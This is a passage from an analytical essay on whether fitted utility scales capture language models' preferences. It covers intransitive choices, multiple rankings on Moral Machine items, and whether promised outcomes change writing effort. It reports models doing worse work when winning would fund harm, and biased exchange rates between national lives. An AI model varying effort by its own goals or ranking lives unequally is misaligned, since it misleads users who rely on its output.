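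These experiments test how models reason about someone else's preferences, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. An open question also differs from a preferential gap, since the agent may have a firm preference that the description leaves out. But the errors in both directions suggest that models may also misuse an "I can't compare these" option in a preference test. The test should include some pairs with an obvious answer, since a model that says it can't compare $10 with $20 is probably misusing the option. It should also include some pairs of identical options, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with their gambles.

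## Does accurate prediction show that there is one scale?

A scale can predict nearly all of a chooser's answers and still fail completely on choices between two particular kinds of item. Suppose a list contains 100 sums of money, 100 rescues, 100 policies, 100 possessions and 100 scientific discoveries. Only 10,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or 8%, match a sum of money with a rescue. If a scale did no better than a coin toss on those pairs but predicted all the other choices correctly, its overall accuracy would still be 96%.

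A scale could predict well even for a chooser whose preferences between kinds are circular. She might prefer any rescue to any sum of money, any sum of money to any policy, and any policy to any rescue, but be consistent about everything else. A scale that ranked rescues above money and money above policies would get every choice between a policy and a rescue wrong, but its overall accuracy would be 92.0%, the same accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

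GPT-4o probably isn't like this chooser, because about 4.8% of all possible sets of three items would be circular for her, roughly twice the rate the study gives for GPT-4o. The accuracy would be the same whether or not GPT-4o were like her, so the evidence comes from counting circular choices.

Overall accuracy is some evidence of how well a scale handles unlike items in general. Four-fifths of the pairs on this list join items of different kinds, so a scale that is right for 92% of all pairs must be right for at least 90% of those. Overall accuracy is much weaker evidence about any two particular kinds, especially if each contains few items. If only 20 of the 500 items were sums of money and 20 were rescues, just 400 pairs would compare money with rescues. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about 8,965 pairs, and a random selection of that size would include about 29 of the 400. An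 estimate of how a model weighs money against lives would depend on those 29 pairs, plus inferences from chains of other comparisons.

### Better baselines than a coin toss

Even if someone's preferences were very crude, a scale could predict her choices more accurately than the 50.3% that Mazeika and colleagues report for a random chooser. Suppose she sorts the 500 outcomes into 250 good ones and 250 bad ones, always picks a good one over a bad one, and otherwise tosses a coin. A two-level scale would predict 75% of her choices. If she used five equal tiers, a five-level scale would predict 90%. A more informative baseline would therefore be a scale with a handful of levels, because comparing against it would show how much a separate number for each outcome improves the predictions.

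Reporting accuracy separately for choices between things of the same kind and choices between things of different kinds would also help. GPT-4o's 92.0% accuracy combines the two. The average of 94.4% in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* comes from 28 scales, each fitted to one model's choices within a single set of outcomes, so it includes no choices between, say, an animal and a policy.

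Even within these sets, average accuracy varied, from 98.6% for religions to 93.7% for animals, 93.4% for countries and 92.1% for policies. The outcomes about religions describe rescuing some number of Christians, Hindus, atheists and so on. All seven models ranked rescues of 1,000 people in the top three places and rescues of one person in the bottom three. A preference for saving more people probably explains much of the accuracy for religions, whereas the policies have no such number in common.

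However, comparing the two accuracies directly could mislead, because pairs across kinds aren't always harder to predict. For example, almost any chooser would prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. A fairer test would take pairs for which the scale predicts the same choice rate, such as 75%, and check whether the model's actual rate is 75% both within and across kinds. If the actual rate were 95% between two sums of money but 55% between a sum of money and a policy, the scale would be failing in the same way as it does for Savage's boy, who chooses among two bicycles and a pony.

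### Predicting the usual answer and predicting the rate

Accuracy counts only whether a scale predicts the more common answer, so it can hide large errors. The next table shows this with made-up choice rates. The squared error is the square of the difference between the actual and predicted rates.

| Choice | Actual rate | Predicted rate | Counts as correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
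| **Kayak over asteroid** | 100% | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| **Kayak over mug** | 60% | 95% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| **Mug over $10** | 55% | 48% | No | 0.0049 |

The prediction for the kayak and the mug is the worst but counts as correct, while the much closer prediction for the mug and the $10 counts as wrong. A researcher who used this scale to measure the gap between the kayak and the mug would greatly overestimate it.

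Accuracy can make a scale look worse than it is, as well as better. If a model has a 55% chance of choosing the mug over $10, a sample of 20 answers will favour the $10 about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect scale would get those cases wrong. The 8% of choices that GPT-4o's scale failed to predict might be mostly near-ties like this, or they might include clear preferences that the scale reverses.

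Counting circular choices has a similar limitation, because it also uses only which item wins more often. The opera ticket and the sums of money had a consistent order, but no single number per item could explain their choice rates. To find such cases, researchers need to look at the rates within sets of three items.

### Testing sets of three

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this for seven models with publicly available parameters. The four tasks, each with 50 items, were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human judgments about self-driving cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task many times, in both orders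 and with four wordings.

The researchers then measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time to meet this condition, so a rate of 75% would be a shortfall of 5 points.

Some shortfalls arise by chance. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues assumed that the rate for any pair depends only on the difference between the two items' overall win rates. They estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case.

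The excess remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so it wasn't just a result of mixing answers to different prompts. It was typically about 3 percentage points, and ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With a large number of answers, even a tiny excess can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its statistical significance.

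Chawla and colleagues' test rules out models in which every item has the same amount of noise. They wrongly include the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which gives each outcome its own variance and so allows violations like those with the opera ticket.

Unequal variances can't explain one of their examples, in which the preferences form a circle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with unequal variances, the item with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, which rules out a circle. However, 50 items form 19,600 sets of three, and a few may look circular by chance. To test the method in *Utility Engineering*, we would need to know how many clear circles there are beyond those expected by chance.

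### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. Suppose that in 70% of its answers a model puts a child's life first, a doctor's second and an ordinary adult's last. In the other 30%, it puts the doctor's first, the ordinary adult's second and the child's last. It will then save the child over the doctor 70% of the time and the doctor over the ordinary adult every time. A single scale that fits both results would have to predict that the model always saves the child over the ordinary adult, but the model does so only 70% of the time.

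To look for such rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry scales. Each scale has a fixed probability of being chosen for any given answer. The answer then either follows the chosen scale or is a coin toss, which allows for the models' tendency to answer some hard questions at random.

They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used rankings. If a model used two rankings equally often, the number would be 2. The human answers to the Moral Machine produced three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6. The next table shows the numbers for the language models. An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably on one solution.

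| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 14B** | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| **Qwen 3.6 35B** | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

In 9 of the 28 cases, one ranking is enough or nearly enough. The highest estimates of the number of rankings are the least certain, because when the researchers simulated answers from a known number of rankings, their method recovered up to four well but did worse with five.

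The Moral Machine results show what a single scale might miss. The most common ranking in the human answers protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second most common protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B matched only the most common human ranking. Gemma 3 12B, an older model from the same family, matched neither, and the two models' overall rankings had a correlation of 0.06. The different human rankings could belong to different people, but different rankings within one language model would mean that two users who ask the same question might get answers based on different priorities.

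The factual tasks make it harder to interpret the rankings as different sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. A city's size is a matter of fact, so these differences are not evidence of different values. Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings in factual tasks to confusion about particular items and those in the Moral Machine to plural values. But the method finds the same statistical pattern in both, so some of the apparent moral diversity could also be confusion.

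A better test is whether the extra rankings help predict new choices. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choice rates in each group from scales fitted to the other four. In most cases, the mixture's squared error was no higher than that of a single Bradley-Terry scale. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives. For jokes and cities, the mixture helped little or not at all, even though it found several rankings for most models. A large effective number therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has several rankings.

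Several rankings can't explain all the violations of transitivity either. One ranking was enough for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, but its choices exceeded the expected shortfall by about 8 points. One was also enough for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, where its choices exceeded the expected shortfall by about 3 points. A single Bradley-Terry scale always satisfies the strong condition, with or without coin tosses, so these violations must have another cause. It may be noise that similar items share, which made law easy to compare with improved law but hard to compare with music. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate shared noise from multiple rankings. They also lack independent evidence for the rankings, such as signs of them in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. The mixture also has no term for the question's wording, so some rankings might be specific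 to particular prompts. For example, half of the prompts for the jokes task described the model as a comedian.

Each task used only one kind of item, so the study doesn't directly test a scale that mixes kinds. It does show that using one kind doesn't guarantee a good fit. Mixed lists could well fit worse, because when items have little in common, people's choices depend more on how easy the items are to compare. We would need to run the same test on a mixed list to see whether language models fit worse too.

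### Getting the same answer in dollars

If a chooser's preferences are all on one scale, different types of question should reveal the same scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tests this using money. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The models then estimated that person's preferences by answering two types of question. One type asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers.

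These answers should be consistent. Suppose a model predicts that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $450, she would gain $100 from buying A and $50 from buying B, so the price of B would have to fall by $50 to make the offers equally attractive. But if the model predicts that they would be equally attractive with B priced $20 higher, its predictions imply different scales and lead to recommending different flights.

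Each model answered each of the 300 questions 15 times. For each type of product and each description of a person, the researchers found the dollar values that best fitted a model's average answers. They gave every item its own value, without assuming how much legroom or an extra bedroom is worth. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because the sets of questions had different structures.

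The errors for the flights were between about $8 and $18, which would matter little to most travellers. For the hotels, they were between $104 and $247, large enough to make the dollar values almost useless for some decisions.

Changing the type of question affected the gaps between items more than their order. For each model, the researchers could compare the two types of question on 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of the pairs, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48. So a change of question might leave an ordinal scale intact in most cases, even when it changes the dollar amounts.

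The researchers also split some comparisons into steps. If a person would pay $30 more for hotel B than for hotel A, and $40 more for C than for B, she should pay $70 more for C than for A. The models' totals often differed from their direct answers, though usually by less than their answers differed when the type of question changed. In a follow-up with only four comparisons, every model's average error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with two. Fitted scales often estimate the gap between distant items by adding up many small gaps, so these estimates may have similar errors.

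All these tests assume that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. Under this assumption, called quasi-linearity, a dollar matters equally at every price. But someone who can afford at most $2,000 a month might give that as her maximum price for both a good apartment and an excellent one, while still thinking that the excellent one is worth $300 more. She would fail the test without being confused about what she wants. The study acknowledges that its model excludes binding budgets and effects of wealth. Some of the inconsistencies might therefore reflect sensible attitudes towards money that this kind of scale can't represent.

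The models were also describing somebody else's preferences, so inconsistent estimates don't show that a model lacks consistent preferences of its own, though they are a problem for a shopping assistant. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other show that people aren't fully consistent either. The study of the models had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than people.

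*AI Wellbeing* makes a rougher comparison using models' own answers. It asked models which of two conversations had made them happier and also had them rate individual conversations from 1 to 7. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47 across 42 models. The measures are related, but a correlation of that size means one explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of the difference may arise because models tend to use only a few of the numbers on the rating scale.

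### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People often work harder when they care about the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* examines whether language models do the same. After fitting the 28 scales, the researchers asked the same seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese passages into English. They told the models that each piece was an entry in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

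A panel of three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which piece was better. The researchers collected 8,400 comparisons. They left out ties, more than half of the total, and counted how often each side won the rest. They then used the same tasks and judges to try other ways of influencing the models.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | Clear improvements (of 28 combinations of model and task) |
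|---|---|---|
| **Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome** | 51.2% | 0 |
| **Plea for maximum effort or no plea** | 76.8% | 25 |
| **"World-class" writer or "skilled" writer** | 61.2% | 10 |
| **Harmful outcome or no outcome** | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one nearly as large as that of a plea for effort.

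Text length provides evidence besides the judges' opinions. Pleas for effort made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, while preferred outcomes made them 0.3 and 1.6 words longer, respectively. Grant abstracts gained about 5 words, but this difference could easily be due to chance, given how many features the researchers examined.

The models weren't already doing their best, since the plea for effort improved their work in nearly every case. A better reward therefore had room to improve it too. The researchers also compared work done for preferred outcomes with work done under the ordinary prompt, which promised funding for a children's hospital but didn't ask for extra effort. The plea had easily beaten this prompt, but the preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so they gave no advantage.

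Larger gaps between the outcomes' fitted scores didn't reliably lead to more wins, which is evidence against the explanation that the outcomes were too similar. The tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rates went up and down across the rest of the range, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero. The models' work was no better when success would save 1,000 people than when no outcome was mentioned. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

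The models might not have believed that a sponsor existed. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the promise. But this doesn't show that they believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a harmful phrase in a prompt might trigger that training whether or not the model believes the promise. A more convincing test would give the model real control over something, such as which of two tasks it receives next.

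Someone can also have a strong preference that doesn't affect their effort. A surgeon may care far more about her own child than about a stranger and still operate on every stranger as carefully as she can. Developers train chatbots to do good work for everyone, so a model's effort might depend on what the user asks for and not on what the model would gain. A plea for effort is an instruction, which a model can follow without any interest in the prize. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that preferences don't control the quality of a model's writing, but they might still affect its decisions.

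The paper goes further and suggests that methods like this one do not find "desires" of the kind that motivate animals, and that apparently misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. The first suggestion has some support, at least for writing tasks. Whether the second is right depends on what a model is doing. A biased ranking of lives could do harm through the advice a model gives or the options it selects, even if it never affects how hard the model works.

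### Preferences that do show up in behaviour

Fitted scales have predicted behaviour better when the behaviour was itself a choice. In the open-ended tests by Mazeika and colleagues, such as the question about saving a painting, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. After the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match a simulated citizen assembly, its forced choices agreed with the assembly's 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2%, but the rate at which it named its highest-scoring option in the open-ended tests fell to 30.0%. The forced-choice and open-ended figures aren't directly comparable, because an open question has more than two possible answers. Still, retraining a model's answers to "A" or "B" questions doesn't guarantee that its open-ended answers will follow its fitted scale more closely.

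*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a similar division in earlier work by Slama and colleagues. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

These are still mostly decisions about what to say. The stop button in *AI Wellbeing* comes closer to a test of action, because pressing it ends the conversation. Models use it to escape bad experiences, which is consistent with the null result for writing. Staying or leaving is a choice between two options, much like the questions used to fit the scale, whereas the writing experiment measured how well a model did a task it had already agreed to do.

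*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for claims that a model is in a good or bad state. The first is whether the claim predicts behaviour in a new setting, and the second is whether several measures agree. The third applies to models that researchers have retrained to change that state, and is whether the retrained model still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history. This matters because a model might act distressed only because the earlier text contains signs of distress.

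The stop button partly meets the requirement for a new setting, but a successful prediction could have other causes. Ren and colleagues obtained the fitted scores by putting transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, as if it had taken part in them, and asking "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" Williams argues that this kind of evidence doesn't distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play. A model might judge that a conversation full of threats is worse, or work out how a helpful assistant would be expected to feel about it, and either could also lead it to press the button.

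Researchers could use the published scores to test some of these explanations. Conversations in which a user makes violent threats score −1.33 on average, and those with a user in crisis score −1.34. If the scores determine when a model leaves, it should end both types of conversation about equally often. If the model has learned to treat threats as a reason to leave and distress as a reason to stay, it should leave the user who makes threats and keep talking to the one in crisis.

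## When does a fitted scale say what is better?

Suppose a hospital lets a nurse choose her own shifts, and a researcher fits a scale to her choices. Night shifts score 2 and day shifts score 1. The table lists four ways to read those numbers and the assumptions each one requires.

| Reading | What it means here | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | She usually chooses nights | The scale fits her choices |
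| **Preference** | She prefers nights, and the gap shows how strongly | Her choices express her preferences, and the gaps measure their strength |
| **Welfare** | Nights are better for her | She is well informed and is judging only her own good |
| **Betterness** | It is better overall that she works nights | Nothing else that matters outweighs her good |

Each step can fail. She may choose nights without preferring them, because she misread the form or always ticks the top box. She may prefer to work nights even though they are bad for her, because she feels a duty to a colleague with young children who can't. And even if nights suit her perfectly, her patients may be safer when she works days. The claim that items really stand in a certain order of value could be about what is better for the person or what is better overall, so anyone who makes it should say which.

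### From choices to preferences

The same choices can fit opposite preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions an extreme case from earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which people always choose whatever satisfies their preferences least. The nurse's true scores would then be −2 for nights and −1 for days. This is implausible, but her choices can't rule it out, so we rule it out by assuming something about the mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would assume that most mistakes come from limited time and attention, so choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what someone wants.

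The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. They rank one option above another for a person only if she never chooses the second when both are available, even when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. By this test, GPT-4o ranks neither $3,000 nor a car above the other, because it picked whichever was labeled "A". Their method therefore leaves some options unranked, whereas a fitted scale would give each a number.

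The criterion is strict. In a Thurstonian model every item wins occasionally, so a researcher who kept every choice could rank almost nothing. Bernheim and Rangel allow the researcher to discard choices that rest on a clear mistake. For example, American visitors to London sometimes step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, not because they wanted to be hit. The ranking then depends on which choices are judged to be mistakes.

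Other economists hope to remove the mistakes from people's choices and recover the "true" preferences behind them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that these economists assume that inside each person is a perfectly rational agent, whose settled preferences are distorted by the person's psychology, and have no evidence that this agent exists. A man might take cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still take whichever came first. He wouldn't be reasoning badly, since no fact about cake or fruit settles how much he should want either.

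Their objection is weak in the case of the visitors to London, who would all agree that they made a mistake. It is much stronger for choices between unlike things, where people may have no settled preference to recover. The same doubt applies to averaging away a language model's bias towards the answer "A".

### From preferences to welfare

Amartya Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" describes two ways of caring about other people. If someone else's suffering makes you miserable, you act from sympathy, and helping is good for you too. If their suffering doesn't make you worse off but you help because you think it is wrong, you act from what Sen calls commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they know is worse for them.

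Sen illustrates this with two boys and two apples, one large and one small. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed, so the second asks which apple he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. This is a good reply if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, but if he would have taken it out of politeness, he has lost something. His choice would have been the same either way, so a scale fitted to it can't show whether he lost anything. Sen's "rational fool" is a person economists describe with "one all-purpose preference ordering" for his choices, his interests and his moral views.

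Hausman keeps the single ordering but denies that it measures welfare. He treats a preference as an overall evaluation that already takes duty, politeness and everything else into account. The first boy may therefore prefer the small apple, all things considered, even though the large one would be better for him. Sen and Hausman disagree about the word "preference", but on either view the nurse who works nights out of duty isn't showing that nights are good for her. Hausman does think preferences are useful evidence of welfare when people are well informed and concerned mainly with their own interests. People often meet these conditions when choosing a mattress, but much less often when choosing a policy.

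Preferences about other people cause a further problem when we add up scores to find the best outcome overall. Suppose two children with the same illness each need an operation, and one has four devoted grandparents while the other is an orphan. If we count everyone's preferences, the grandparents' wishes add to the first child's total, so the orphan gets lower priority. One remedy is to count only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life. Researchers would then have to ask a different question, because people asked "Which outcome would you prefer?" may also consider everyone else.

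People also adapt their preferences to hardship, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. A woman who grew up where girls never went to school may rank a new cooking pot above an education. Her answers could be sincere and stable and fit a scale perfectly, and more questions of the same sort would only confirm the ranking. Telling her more about schools may or may not change her mind, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences shaped by oppression or addiction raise a question that better information doesn't answer. We need some view about what makes a life go well before we can say that her ranking is a poor guide to her welfare.

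### Do the gaps measure how much better?

Even if a scale avoids these problems and ranks outcomes by how good they are for one person, we still need to know whether the gaps between its scores measure how much better one outcome is than another. This matters when a gain for one person means a loss for someone else.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, the overall value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The first assumption is that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person and the ranking by how good they are overall all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

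Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the main step with an example about fruit, simplified here. Priya likes apples, Sam likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A coin toss decides what they get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | Apple for Priya, strawberry for Sam | Coconuts for both |
| **Lottery 2** | Apple for Priya, coconut for Sam | Coconut for Priya, strawberry for Sam |

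In both lotteries, Priya has an even chance of an apple and Sam has an even chance of a strawberry. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If we set the overall value of two coconuts at zero, the value of the apple and strawberry together must equal the value of the apple alone plus the value of the strawberry alone. Someone who cares about equality might deny that the lotteries are equally good overall, because in the first lottery Priya and Sam are sure to do equally well or equally badly.

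Harsanyi thought he had given a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Sen objected that Harsanyi had shown only that overall value is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. These numbers represent how someone ranks lotteries, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that they measure her well-being. In 1991 the economist John Weymark developed the objection, arguing that other numbers would represent the same ranking equally well if we changed the rule for evaluating lotteries to match them.

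For example, suppose a woman's possible jobs have utilities of 1, 2 and 4. We can transform each utility u into 4 − 4/u.

| | Bad job | Fair job | Good job | Coin toss between bad and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original scores** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Transformed scores** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

With the original scores, we evaluate a lottery by taking the average. With the transformed ones, we convert each score back to the original, take the average, and transform the result. Both methods rank the coin toss above the fair job, and they agree about every other lottery too. But the step from the fair job to the good one is twice as large as the step from the bad job to the fair one on the original scale, and half as large on the transformed scale. (Squaring Carla's utilities gave a false prediction about her choices because the averaging rule stayed the same.)

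The difference matters when two people have these same scores and we must either give both of them fair jobs or give one a good job and the other a bad one. On the original scale, the equal outcome totals 4 and the unequal one totals 5. On the transformed scale, the totals are 4 and 3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the unequal outcome is better if we give both people equal weight. But if the transformed scores measure well-being, satisfying his conditions means choosing less total well-being, which no utilitarian would accept.

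### The defence of Harsanyi

Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to represent people's interests whenever we choose a policy, it is pointless to deny that they measure welfare. This doesn't answer Sen, who asked why we should use them that way.

Broome offers a better defence, which drops preferences from the theorem and applies the axioms directly to what is better for each person and what is better overall. This avoids the problems of duty and error, because a woman's mistaken preferences no longer affect what is good for her. Broome also doubts that we have any clear prior idea of how much better one thing is than another. If we don't, lotteries can supply one, just as they fixed the gaps between Carla's utilities.

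In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can't say whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until we know whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, Greaves argues, "well-being" was probably not precise enough before the 1940s to settle how large the gaps between levels of well-being were. Harsanyi could therefore make the word more precise without changing the subject, and his theorem then supports utilitarianism in that more precise sense.

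Sen would reply that we can judge gaps in well-being by introspection, without thinking about lotteries. Greaves considers other ways to measure the gaps, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. But the number of levels might not reflect how much the states differ in importance. A scale based on lotteries at least reflects how much risk is worth taking to get from one state to the other.

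Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi differently. They start with a utilitarian who already has a measure of everyone's well-being and ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the utilitarian's measure must have the same relative gaps as the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. In the job example, the measure would have to match the original scores, except that its zero point and unit could differ. Greaves thinks the proof assumes what is in doubt, namely that there is a definite measure of well-being to start with.

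In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat the gaps on the scale as meaningful.

Broome's defence applies to rankings of lotteries by how good they are for someone, but fitted scales rarely start from such rankings. The gaps between items on a fitted scale usually come from choice rates, which also depend on how consistently someone chooses. Even with lotteries, a person may turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk, and her utilities then reflect both that dislike and how good the prizes are for her.

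The theorem also doesn't show how a unit of Priya's utility compares with a unit of Sam's, and Greaves accepts that it supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism. If we multiply all of Priya's utilities by 10, they represent her ranking just as well, but an unweighted sum would then favour her in nearly every conflict. Anyone who adds up scores from different people has to justify the choice of units separately.

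### Coherent preferences can be bad ones

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to each of three steps they argue most of these researchers take: treating values as preferences, representing preferences with a utility or reward function, and building systems to maximise that function.

One objection is that a utility function cannot represent incommensurable values. In one example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference. An assistant that scored both options would still rank one higher, and might steer her towards that option before she had made up her mind.

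Coherence doesn't make preferences acceptable. An official who counts one American life as equal to five Norwegian ones can have coherent preferences. Expected utility theory covers how to pursue the preferences people have, but not why animals' lives matter or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. On Rabinowicz's account, one thing is better than another only if we are rationally required to prefer it, and consistent choices don't show that a preference is required.

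The ratings developers collect raise the same difficulty. Suppose users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Their answers may be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but don't account for the copyright holders or the law. More answers of this kind wouldn't show that developers ought to build it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. They worry more about assistants that work across many tasks, because an assistant that scored everything on one scale would have a reason to talk users into requests that were easier to satisfy. They suggest that it should rank outcomes within each task but have no preference between tasks. In reply to the argument that gaps in preferences expose an agent to money pumps, they cite work showing that such an agent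 can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

They would align AI systems with standards for particular roles, such as that of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This deals well with the official's case, since a rule against ranking people by nationality could override his preferences. But standards conflict too. An assistant that should be both helpful and harmless needs a way to handle a request when answering it would be very helpful but slightly risky. If its developers don't state how much risk is acceptable, the assistant will still learn some tradeoff from its training.

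*Utility Engineering*, which appeared about six months later, takes nearly the opposite view. It found that more capable models fit a single scale better. Despite the limits of forced choice, this is some evidence against the idea that advanced systems might remain incoherent, but a better fit has no bearing on whether the preferences are acceptable.

### What an exchange rate could be evidence of

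GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life could be a judgment the model endorses, a forecast of what it will do, or evidence about its welfare, and each possibility needs a different test.

For the rate to count as a judgment the model endorses, the model should accept it when a researcher states it in plain words, and give reasons that would support it. The rate should also stay roughly the same when the model reasons before answering, and when the question specifies who will die. The published rate fails this second test, because rates move towards one to one under both changes. Acceptance alone would be weak evidence, since developers can train a model to accept or reject almost any statement about the value of lives.

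A fitted scale can serve as a forecast even if the model disagrees with it, as long as it predicts decisions that weren't used to fit it. If the scale values one Japanese person as much as ten Americans, it predicts that a model allocating a rescue budget will choose one Japanese person over eight Americans, but twelve Americans over one Japanese person. If the model favours Japanese people only when the numbers are equal, it is biased, but the ten-to-one rate greatly exaggerates the bias.

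To learn about a model's own welfare, researchers would need its choices about things that happen to it, because its rates between strangers' lives are not evidence about how it fares. They would also need some reason to think that it can fare well or badly at all. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) shows how hard it is to find such a reason. The study borrows a method from research on animals, which will put up with more extreme temperatures for tastier food. This behavior is some evidence that animals feel pleasure and pain, partly because their nervous systems resemble ours.

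The researchers gave nine language models, all now several generations old, a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In one version, they told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a "momentary feeling of pain" and gave its intensity on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched to a lower number once it was bad enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was, much as Anna refuses to trade rescues for money.

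One could turn each switching point into an exchange rate between points and pain. But when the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, GPT-4o no longer had a clear switching point, and Command R+ went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". More importantly, the pain existed only in the description, and a model could make the same choices by imitating what people write about pain. The study therefore presents its results as evidence that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, not as a test of whether models feel them.

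### Why use a common scale anyway?

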